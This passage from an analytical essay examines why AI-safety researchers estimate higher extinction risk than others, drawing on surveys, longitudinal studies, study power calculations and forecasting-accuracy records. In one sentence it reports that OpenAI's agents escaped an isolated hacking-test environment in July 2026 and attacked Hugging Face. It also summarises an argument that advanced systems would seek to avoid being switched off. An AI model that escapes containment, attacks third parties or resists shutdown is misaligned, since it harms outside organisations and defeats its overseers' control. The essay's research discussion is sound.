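Suppose we combine equal numbers of Summit attendees and AI authors. The mean was 34.1% for the attendees and 16.2% for the authors, so each is about 9 points from the combined average, and the variance between them is about 80. The variance within the groups averages about 557. Membership of one group or the other therefore accounts for

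80 ÷ (80 + 557) = 13%

of the total variance. The remaining 87% is disagreement within the groups, even though the medians were 25% and 5%. The calculation ignores the differences in wording and the two years between the surveys, so it is only a rough guide.

This spread is a problem for a strong version of the exposure explanation, in which newcomers adopt the local estimate. If they did, the attendees' answers should be much closer together than those of researchers who rarely discuss extinction. The attendees might have taken their estimates from several smaller circles with different norms, which would fit the gap between MIRI and other organisations in 2021. But the spread is equally a problem for the view that the evidence is strong and everyone who studies it will come to agree.

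Some of the spread probably reflects different readings of the question, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought people might well lose control permanently, and that this would not necessarily make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived.

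Critics of the poll were more concerned about who had been invited. One argued that the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, asked them to read memos by central proponents of those ideas, and then reported their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The complaint was mainly about the poll's questions on spending, where attendees wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. An organiser agreed that the invitations favoured a certain outlook, but said that attendees' votes had determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

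Another critic named five groups that the invitations might have missed, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee guessed that about half of the five were decently represented. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the median, since its staff gave such high answers in 2021, and more academics would probably have lowered it. A third critic pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect very powerful systems soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a meeting on existential security. Surveys of AI safety may therefore miss people with low estimates partly because those people describe their field differently.

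### Communities that form around knowledge

Defenders of the expertise explanation can reply that we should expect knowledgeable people to cluster. Earthquake specialists attend the same conferences, read the same journals and agree with one another more than with the public, but we don't conclude that they simply adopted their colleagues' beliefs. People who understand a neglected problem will look for others who do, so a community with unusual beliefs may form because its members have unusual knowledge.

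The reply works well for the difference between safety researchers and other AI researchers, where knowledge and community go together, but less well for differences among safety researchers. MIRI's staff could say that they have studied the central problem of alignment longest, and OpenAI's could say that they have the most experience with the most capable systems. Either claim would explain why that group's estimate was better, but because both groups can make such a claim, it doesn't help an outsider choose between them.

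People without much specialist knowledge can also cluster around high estimates. The self-selected audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before anyone spoke, well above the Summit's 34%. The wording and format were different, and some of the audience may have known the subject well. Still, people interested enough to attend an evening lecture seem to give estimates as high as those of people who work on AI risk.

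### Equal depth, different company

To answer the reply, a survey would have to compare people with the same safety depth inside and outside the community. People could count as inside if, for example, they regularly attend effective altruism events, work for an organisation with the same funders, or have most of their professional friends in the community. Existing surveys give a rough idea of two of the four possible groups.

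| | Little knowledge of the safety literature | Deep knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the community | About 5% | Unknown |
| Inside the community | Unknown | About 25% |

If knowledge makes the difference, the deeply read outsiders should give about 25% and insiders who have read little about 5%. If the community makes the difference, these figures should be reversed. Insiders who have read little are easy to find, because safety organisations employ accountants, event planners and office managers, who eat lunch with the researchers but don't need to study alignment for their work. If their estimates matched the researchers', knowledge of the literature could hardly be the reason. This result would not separate selection from exposure, because the organisations might have hired people who were already worried.

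Outsiders who have read deeply about AI risk are harder to find. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration may qualify, but the organisers recruited them because they were sceptical, so their low estimates can't show how reading affects outsiders' estimates in general.

Even a survey that didn't choose people for their views would face a similar problem. People who read the literature and become alarmed may join the community, while those who aren't convinced have little reason to. The remaining outsiders would give low estimates partly because people with high estimates had joined. Researchers could reduce this bias by counting recent joiners as outsiders if they did most of their reading before joining.

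The survey would also need to be larger than most in this field. If estimates in each group have a standard deviation of 24 points, as at the Summit, a study needs about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in means. The panel of 272 risk specialists would be a good place to start, because the organisers checked its members' experience. 125 of them claimed expertise on AI that pursues its own goals. If half of those 125 had close ties to effective altruism, asking them about those ties and about extinction would be enough to detect a difference of about 12 points.

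## Whether people change their estimates after entering the field

Both kinds of selection predict that people's risk estimates are already high when they enter the field, while expertise and exposure predict a rise afterwards. Telling these explanations apart requires at least two estimates from the same person, one from around the time of entry.

Nobody seems to have tracked whether people change their estimates after they start working on AI risk. Researchers have tracked the estimates of other people, mostly AI researchers and members of the public, over a few minutes, an evening, half a year or three years.

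### Different people in each survey

The ESPAI median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this could have happened without any AI researcher changing their estimate, because different people may have answered each year. The organisers draw a new list of authors for each wave, and Grace and colleagues describe the people they compare across waves only as "a similar participant pool".

The change is also smaller than a doubling suggests, because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. The share of respondents giving 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. Differences between versions of the question may explain part of this rise, since the 51% combines answers to three versions, and in 2023 51% of respondents to one version had already given 10% or more.

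The question about the five long-run effects of very capable machines got a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016. A separate team got 2% from a similar question in 2019, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports 5% again. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried, or the 2019 team may have reached researchers who were less worried to begin with.

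### Forty-nine researchers, three years apart

The team behind the 2019 survey also tried to follow individuals over time by writing to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. As far as they knew, nobody had recontacted the respondents of an AI forecasting survey before. The table shows the year by which each group thought there was a 50% chance that machines would match or outperform people at nearly all work.

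| Group | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Different people in each year | 2058 | 2060 |
| The same 49 people in both years | 2062 | 2076 |

The separate samples suggest that opinion hardly changed in three years. The people who answered twice pushed their forecasts back by 14 years, but there were only 49 of them, and Zhang and colleagues found that the shift was not statistically significant.

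The separate samples also answered different questions. The 2016 respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the new respondents in 2019 estimated when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical worker. The easier standard should have produced an earlier date, but the 2019 date was slightly later, so the comparison may hide a real shift towards longer forecasts. The 49 people surveyed in both years answered the original question each time.

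People who answer twice are not typical either. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers from Asian universities had expected such machines much sooner. Their lower response rate may be why the 49 initially gave a later date than the 2016 sample as a whole.

These findings are about when powerful machines will arrive. Zhang and colleagues also asked about the five long-run effects, but they combined the returning respondents' answers with everyone else's, so the paper doesn't show whether anyone's estimate of an extremely bad outcome changed. The individual answers might show this, but the respondents were people who had published machine-learning papers, and few of them are likely to have taken up work on AI risk between the surveys.

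### Five minutes of reading

Field's survey includes the only randomised test of the arguments on AI experts. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, spent less than five minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. Stuart Russell's text summarised the fear that people will fail to align AI, Bill Joy's was an older warning about several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's was a vivid story set in the near future. The control, a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, did not discuss extinction or systems that outperform people.

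After reading the texts, people were slightly less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects, though readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected to the reasoning, for instance to extending a trend line into the future. Field interprets the result as showing that experts' worldviews are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive about them.

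The sample was too small to support much of a conclusion. Of the 111 respondents, 87 got as far as the part after the reading, or about 22 per text. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between one text and the control, at the usual 5% significance level, the difference would have to be about

2.8 × *s* × √(2 ÷ 22)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings and 2.8 is the sum of two standard values, 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80%. If *s* was 0.7 points on the five-point scale, which is a guess, the answer is 0.6 points. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. A text could therefore have closed a third of that gap without the test reliably detecting it.

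The control text may also have made people think about the dangers of AI, which would shrink any difference between its readers and the others. Because Field measured agreement with statements, the test doesn't show how many percentage points a reader's risk estimate moved.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of the same people's risk estimates before and after an event on one evening in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spent 13 minutes summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

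The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
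| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average rise of 6 points is small next to the gap that already existed. Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate was 34 points above that of the AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Afterwards it was 41 points above, so more than four-fifths of the final gap was there before the talk. Differences in wording explain some of that, since the Harvard question asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Still, a large gap before the talk is what selection would produce.

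The audience's high estimates may have come from what they had learned earlier, since over 80% of them had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. The lecture is therefore a late point to start measuring, as the first day of university may be for economics students.

People who already knew more changed their estimates less, which is what we would expect if people were learning, because someone who already knows an argument learns nothing from hearing it again. But the groups had arrived with similar estimates. If earlier talks and books had raised people's estimates by about 10 points, and the rises had lasted, the people who knew most should have arrived with the highest estimates. Perhaps such rises fade, or perhaps people who know little about AI risk only attend an evening about extinction if they are already unusually worried.

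After the event, the people who knew most gave lower risk estimates than the newcomers did. Someone who surveyed the audience only then would have found that people who knew more worried less, and might have attributed this pattern to expertise when the event had produced it.

The rise is uncertain. No comparison group filled in the form twice without hearing the talk, and people may have felt pressure to report more worry after listening to a speaker who argues that AI will kill everyone. The middle answers were bands 20 points wide, so a move from 39% to 41% counted as a 20-point change. Nobody asked the audience again a month later to see whether the rise had lasted.

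### An hour's conversation and an email

The longest follow-up of people who had heard the arguments comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates presented two arguments and discussed the researchers' reactions. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

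*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted five to six months after their interviews answered a short follow-up. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had taken some new action in their work. This seems a much bigger effect than Field found, and an hour of conversation with someone who answers your objections probably does more than five minutes with a text.

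The two studies measured different things, though. Field compared ratings that people had given before and after reading. Gates asked people whether they thought they had changed, yes or no. A researcher who came away thinking the arguments were weaker than expected could truthfully say yes, and so could one who now expected powerful AI sooner but was no more afraid of it. Some may have said yes out of politeness, because the person asking had also interviewed them. Nobody recorded a risk estimate at either date.

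People who said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something were much more likely to later report a lasting effect, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. Gates otherwise found it hard to predict who would change, and neither sympathy for the arguments nor expectations about the arrival of advanced AI helped. None of the people who took a new action at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, which suggests that a study of entrants shouldn't rely on guessing in advance who they will be.

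### From an hour to a career

Unlike studies of careers, brief tests mostly separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of colleagues and jobs. A researcher who reads Russell's passage alone has no colleagues to agree with and no job to protect. If a few pages had doubled people's estimates, that would have been good evidence that ordinary AI researchers give low estimates because they haven't encountered the case for concern. The weak results count a little against that view.

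These studies provide much less evidence about the effect of years of work in the field. Someone who takes up alignment research will spend perhaps 2,000 hours on it in the first year, watch models fail in ways nobody planned, and hear most of the objections along with the replies. The longest exposure with estimates from before and after is still the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose sceptics hardly changed their estimates over a median of 80 hours.

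Short tests also can't rule out an effect of exposure to colleagues. People who adopt their colleagues' estimates presumably do so over months of lunches and meetings, which a lecture can't reproduce.

In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. If the class changed their minds, that is evidence against the idea that technical knowledge makes people less worried. But students were surveyed only once, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to take the class.

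Courses on AI safety would be a better place to look. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group on machine learning, trends in AI capabilities, how training can give a system the wrong goals, and policy. Students apply before they start, so the organisers could ask for their risk estimates on the application form, then ask again in the last week and a year later. No such course appears to have published these figures.

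### The people who leave

The evidence about people who leave consists of a few individual stories, and the best-known leavers are worried about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. According to SMARTmania, Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told the same interviewers that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger.

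In the attrition model, the less worried people leave and the average rises. If the most worried people are the ones resigning from AI companies, a survey of company staff would show a falling average and understate how worried the companies' researchers had become. Coxon and Ladish each left an employer but still speak publicly about the danger, so a survey of the whole field could reach them. The field's average would rise if people who stopped worrying left for other work, but they have little reason to announce it, and newspapers have little reason to report it.

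### The study nobody has done

The missing study would record people's risk estimates when they apply for their first course, fellowship or job in AI safety, before they learn what their future colleagues think. Researchers would then ask them again every year, with the same wording, even if they had left the field.

The number of people it needs depends on how much individuals' changes vary. For a chance of 80% of detecting an average change of *d* points at 5% significance,

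*n* = (2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is again the standard deviation of the changes, this time in percentage points. If *s* is 20, detecting an average change of 5 points takes (2.8 × 20 ÷ 5)², or about 125 people. Comparing the changes in two communities takes twice as many in each, about 250, because chance affects both averages.

| Change or difference to detect | People needed to detect an average change | People needed in each of two communities |
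|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 31 | 63 |
| 5 points | 125 | 250 |
| 3 points | 350 | 700 |
| 2 points | 780 | 1,570 |

The 20 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. If estimates at each date have a standard deviation σ, and people's earlier and later answers have a correlation *r*, then

*s* = σ × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

At the Summit on Existential Security, σ was about 24 points, so an *s* of 20 corresponds to a correlation of 0.65 between people's first and later answers. If the correlation were 0.8, *s* would be about 15, and about 70 people would be enough to detect an average change of 5 points. If the correlation were 0.5, it would take about 180.

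Keeping in touch with entrants would be harder than recruiting them. Zhang and colleagues got matched answers from 14% of the people they wrote to, and at that rate a study would need about 900 entrants to finish with 125. Gates, who had spoken to each researcher in person, got replies from 95%, which would lower the number to about 130. But Gates followed up after only half a year and asked very short questions, so a realistic number is somewhere in between.

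Losing touch with people who had stopped worrying would also exaggerate any rise in estimates. The organisers should therefore spend most of their effort on finding people who have left the field, and a large gift card for a two-minute survey would be worth the cost.

Events would also change everyone's estimates, whether or not they entered the field. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and many people who had never worked on AI safety may have become more worried that month. The study therefore needs a comparison group of people who wanted to enter the field but didn't, such as applicants a course had no room for. If entrants' estimates rose from 15% to 25% while rejected applicants' estimates rose from 15% to 20%, only half of the entrants' rise would be due to entering. When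 a course has more good applicants than places, the organisers could fill the last places by lottery, so that the two groups differed only by chance.

To separate expertise from exposure as well, the study would need trainees who read the same material among colleagues with different views of the risk. One group might study the alignment literature at a safety organisation and the other at an ordinary machine-learning laboratory where most people think the risk is small. With 250 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a gap of 5 points, but few safety programmes have that many trainees, so several would have to pool theirs over a few years.

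The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters whose views on AI the institute already tracks every month. Its members were established when they joined, so the panel can't show what they estimated when they entered their fields. But the institute could recruit newcomers to AI safety in the same way and ask them the same question each year.

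A cheaper version could compare people's current estimates with ones they recorded before entering the field. Some fellowships and employers may have kept old application forms that asked about the probability of catastrophe, and some people published an estimate online. These records would cover only part of the field, and people who publish their estimates may be unusual, but recorded estimates, unlike people's memories of them, don't change over time.

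## Whether people with higher estimates forecast better

Following newcomers would take years, but some forecasts about AI can already be checked. If specialists understand AI better than other people do, they should have predicted more accurately what AI systems would be able to do one or three years later. Fear or agreement with frightened colleagues would not have improved their scores, because forecasts are scored against what happened.

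The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave 20% scores 0.64, so lower is better. Luck affects any one score a lot, but it affects an average over many unrelated questions much less.

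### The tournament's first results

The XPT asked 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports participants' accuracy on those 38, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain that gap. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

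On AI, the two groups were not level. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
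| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Each row favours the experts by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7. The four results aren't independent, because AI models improved faster than people expected at many things at once. If they amount to a single result, a reader who began by thinking either group equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now put the odds at between 2 and 4 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying the factors, as if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

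This fits the prediction that expertise should make specialists better at forecasting AI, but the results on climate technology suggest another explanation. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected more change than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would expect this pattern if people tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field and AI happened to have a boom.

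### Accuracy and risk estimates

The institute also tested whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower risk estimates. It sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. For every long-term risk, the correlation between accuracy and estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant.

That result is awkward for both sides. If knowledge made people more worried, the worried should have scored better, and if low estimates came from good judgement, the unworried should have. But the test was too weak to rule out either. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. Luck also blurs the scores, which shrinks any real correlation to

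observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If half the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, which the tournament could easily have missed. The scores also covered many subjects, so they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

A deeper difficulty is that worried and unworried participants mostly agreed about the near future, so the outcomes can show little about which group forecasts better. The tournament's original report, quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

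Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no disaster will have an excellent record until a disaster happens, so a good record on such questions is weak evidence for a low risk estimate.

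Suppose 38 independent questions each ask about a different unlikely disaster. One forecaster gives every disaster a 3% chance and another gives every disaster 0.4%, roughly the XPT's medians for AI extinction by 2100 among experts and superforecasters respectively. If no disaster happens, the first forecaster had given that result a probability of 0.97³⁸, or 31%, and the second 0.996³⁸, or 86%. A reader who began by thinking the two sets of estimates equally likely to be right should now give the second set a 73% chance. That is a modest shift from 38 questions, and the actual questions about AI extinction provide far less evidence. The groups' medians for extinction by 2030 were 0.02% and 0.0001%, so if humanity survives until then, both groups will have given that result almost the same probability.

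The experts who finished the tournament may not be typical of experts, either, because about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were unusually patient with forecasting and may have been better at it than those who left. One commenter suggested instead that they were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more receptive to arguments about extinction.

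Some excellent forecasters do give high estimates. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford had done very well in a blogger's yearly contests, and that all three gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that three cases prove little and that people in the same community may share opinions as well as talent.

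### Predicting other people's forecasts

The XPT also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted one another's forecasts, to give each of them a score for what the institute calls intersubjective accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had proposed tournaments that hold people strictly accountable for their answers to short-term questions while testing new methods for long-term debates, which tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

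Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI. This may be evidence for the lower estimates, because predicting an opponent's answers requires understanding the opponent's reasons, and someone who understands both sides is probably a better judge than someone who understands only one. However, the institute presented the measure only as something to test.

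The measure has a built-in bias when most people give low estimates. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose each participant's guess at the group's median is

guess = (1 − *w*) × true median + *w* × own estimate

where *w* is how far their own opinion colours the guess. The error is then *w* times the distance between their own estimate and the median. With a median of 1% and a *w* of 0.3 for everybody, the results are as follows.

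| Own estimate | Guess at the median | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.73% | 0.27 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 9.7% | 8.7 |

All four people are equally good at judging what others think, but the worried ones score worse because an estimate can be at most one percentage point below a median of 1% but many points above it. If the evidence supported 10%, the person who said 10% would still score worse than the person who said 0.1%. People score better the closer they are to the majority, so the measure is only as good as the majority's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which may reflect the same effect.

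Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowledge of machine learning can hardly be the reason for expecting more nuclear deaths, so a general tendency to give high numbers or expect disaster probably accounts for some of the differences on AI. This evidence is weaker than the same pattern for supervolcanoes would be, because AI could make both wars and diseases more dangerous. Belonging to the same community could also contribute. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement's reading covers all three dangers.

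### A mostly worried group of forecasters

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. They answered between the end of November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and came mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Their risk estimates were high, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares their median forecasts with the results.

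| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
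| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, which is very good calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

These worried people did not always expect bad news. They overestimated public concern, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's safety assessments would raise the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which Epoch AI judged had happened. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unsettled because OpenAI had replaced the framework that defined those levels. Forecasting records contain so many questions about mathematics test scores partly because these are much easier to settle than questions about danger.

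Good forecasts from a mostly worried group don't show that worry and accuracy go together, because a less worried group might have done as well. These forecasts also looked only about a year ahead, so they aren't comparable with the XPT's. Within the survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can also expect powerful AI soon without expecting a catastrophe. The survey recorded both views, and its organisers charted the forecasts by risk estimate, so comparing scores the same way would take little extra work.

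### Experts who underestimated progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports more recent forecasts from the institute's monthly panel, LEAP. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

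The error looks smaller measured in problems than in years. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one and together had solved three, so when GPT-5.2 solved five, the total rose by two.

A later survey of the panel supports the same conclusion. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had measured a record of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. During the survey, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

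In 2022, superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than experts did, but by 2026 they predicted progress as fast or faster. Their median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. We would expect this if the experts had been right earlier about how important AI would become.

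Although the two groups agreed about AI's importance, about 70% of the superforecasters expected its overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. The institute says it wants to identify its most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. Their risk estimates would be the most useful of these beliefs, provided that the institute chose the panellists before looking at the estimates.

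### From progress to catastrophe

The probability of an AI catastrophe this century is roughly the product of two others:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI)

Forecasts of benchmarks mainly test how well people predict whether powerful AI will arrive. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both groups thought powerful AI by 2100 was about 90% likely. Dividing their final estimates of a catastrophe by that probability gives a probability of catastrophe, if powerful AI arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about whether powerful AI would lead to a catastrophe. If the sceptics had become certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate would have risen only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

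The sceptics' error about AI progress should still count somewhat against their risk estimates. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, which raises the second factor too. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and AI has not. But enthusiasts with no fear of powerful AI expected rapid progress as firmly as worried people did, and could have forecast the benchmarks correctly.

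People can agree on benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about real work.

Estimating the second factor requires a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if something else does. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to conditional forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People may not have the same weakness.

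In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the interviewees' estimates. They then had people judge how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A forecasting record on questions like these would be better evidence about risk estimates than a record on questions about mathematics tests.

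The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. Neither result will show whether such a system would be dangerous.
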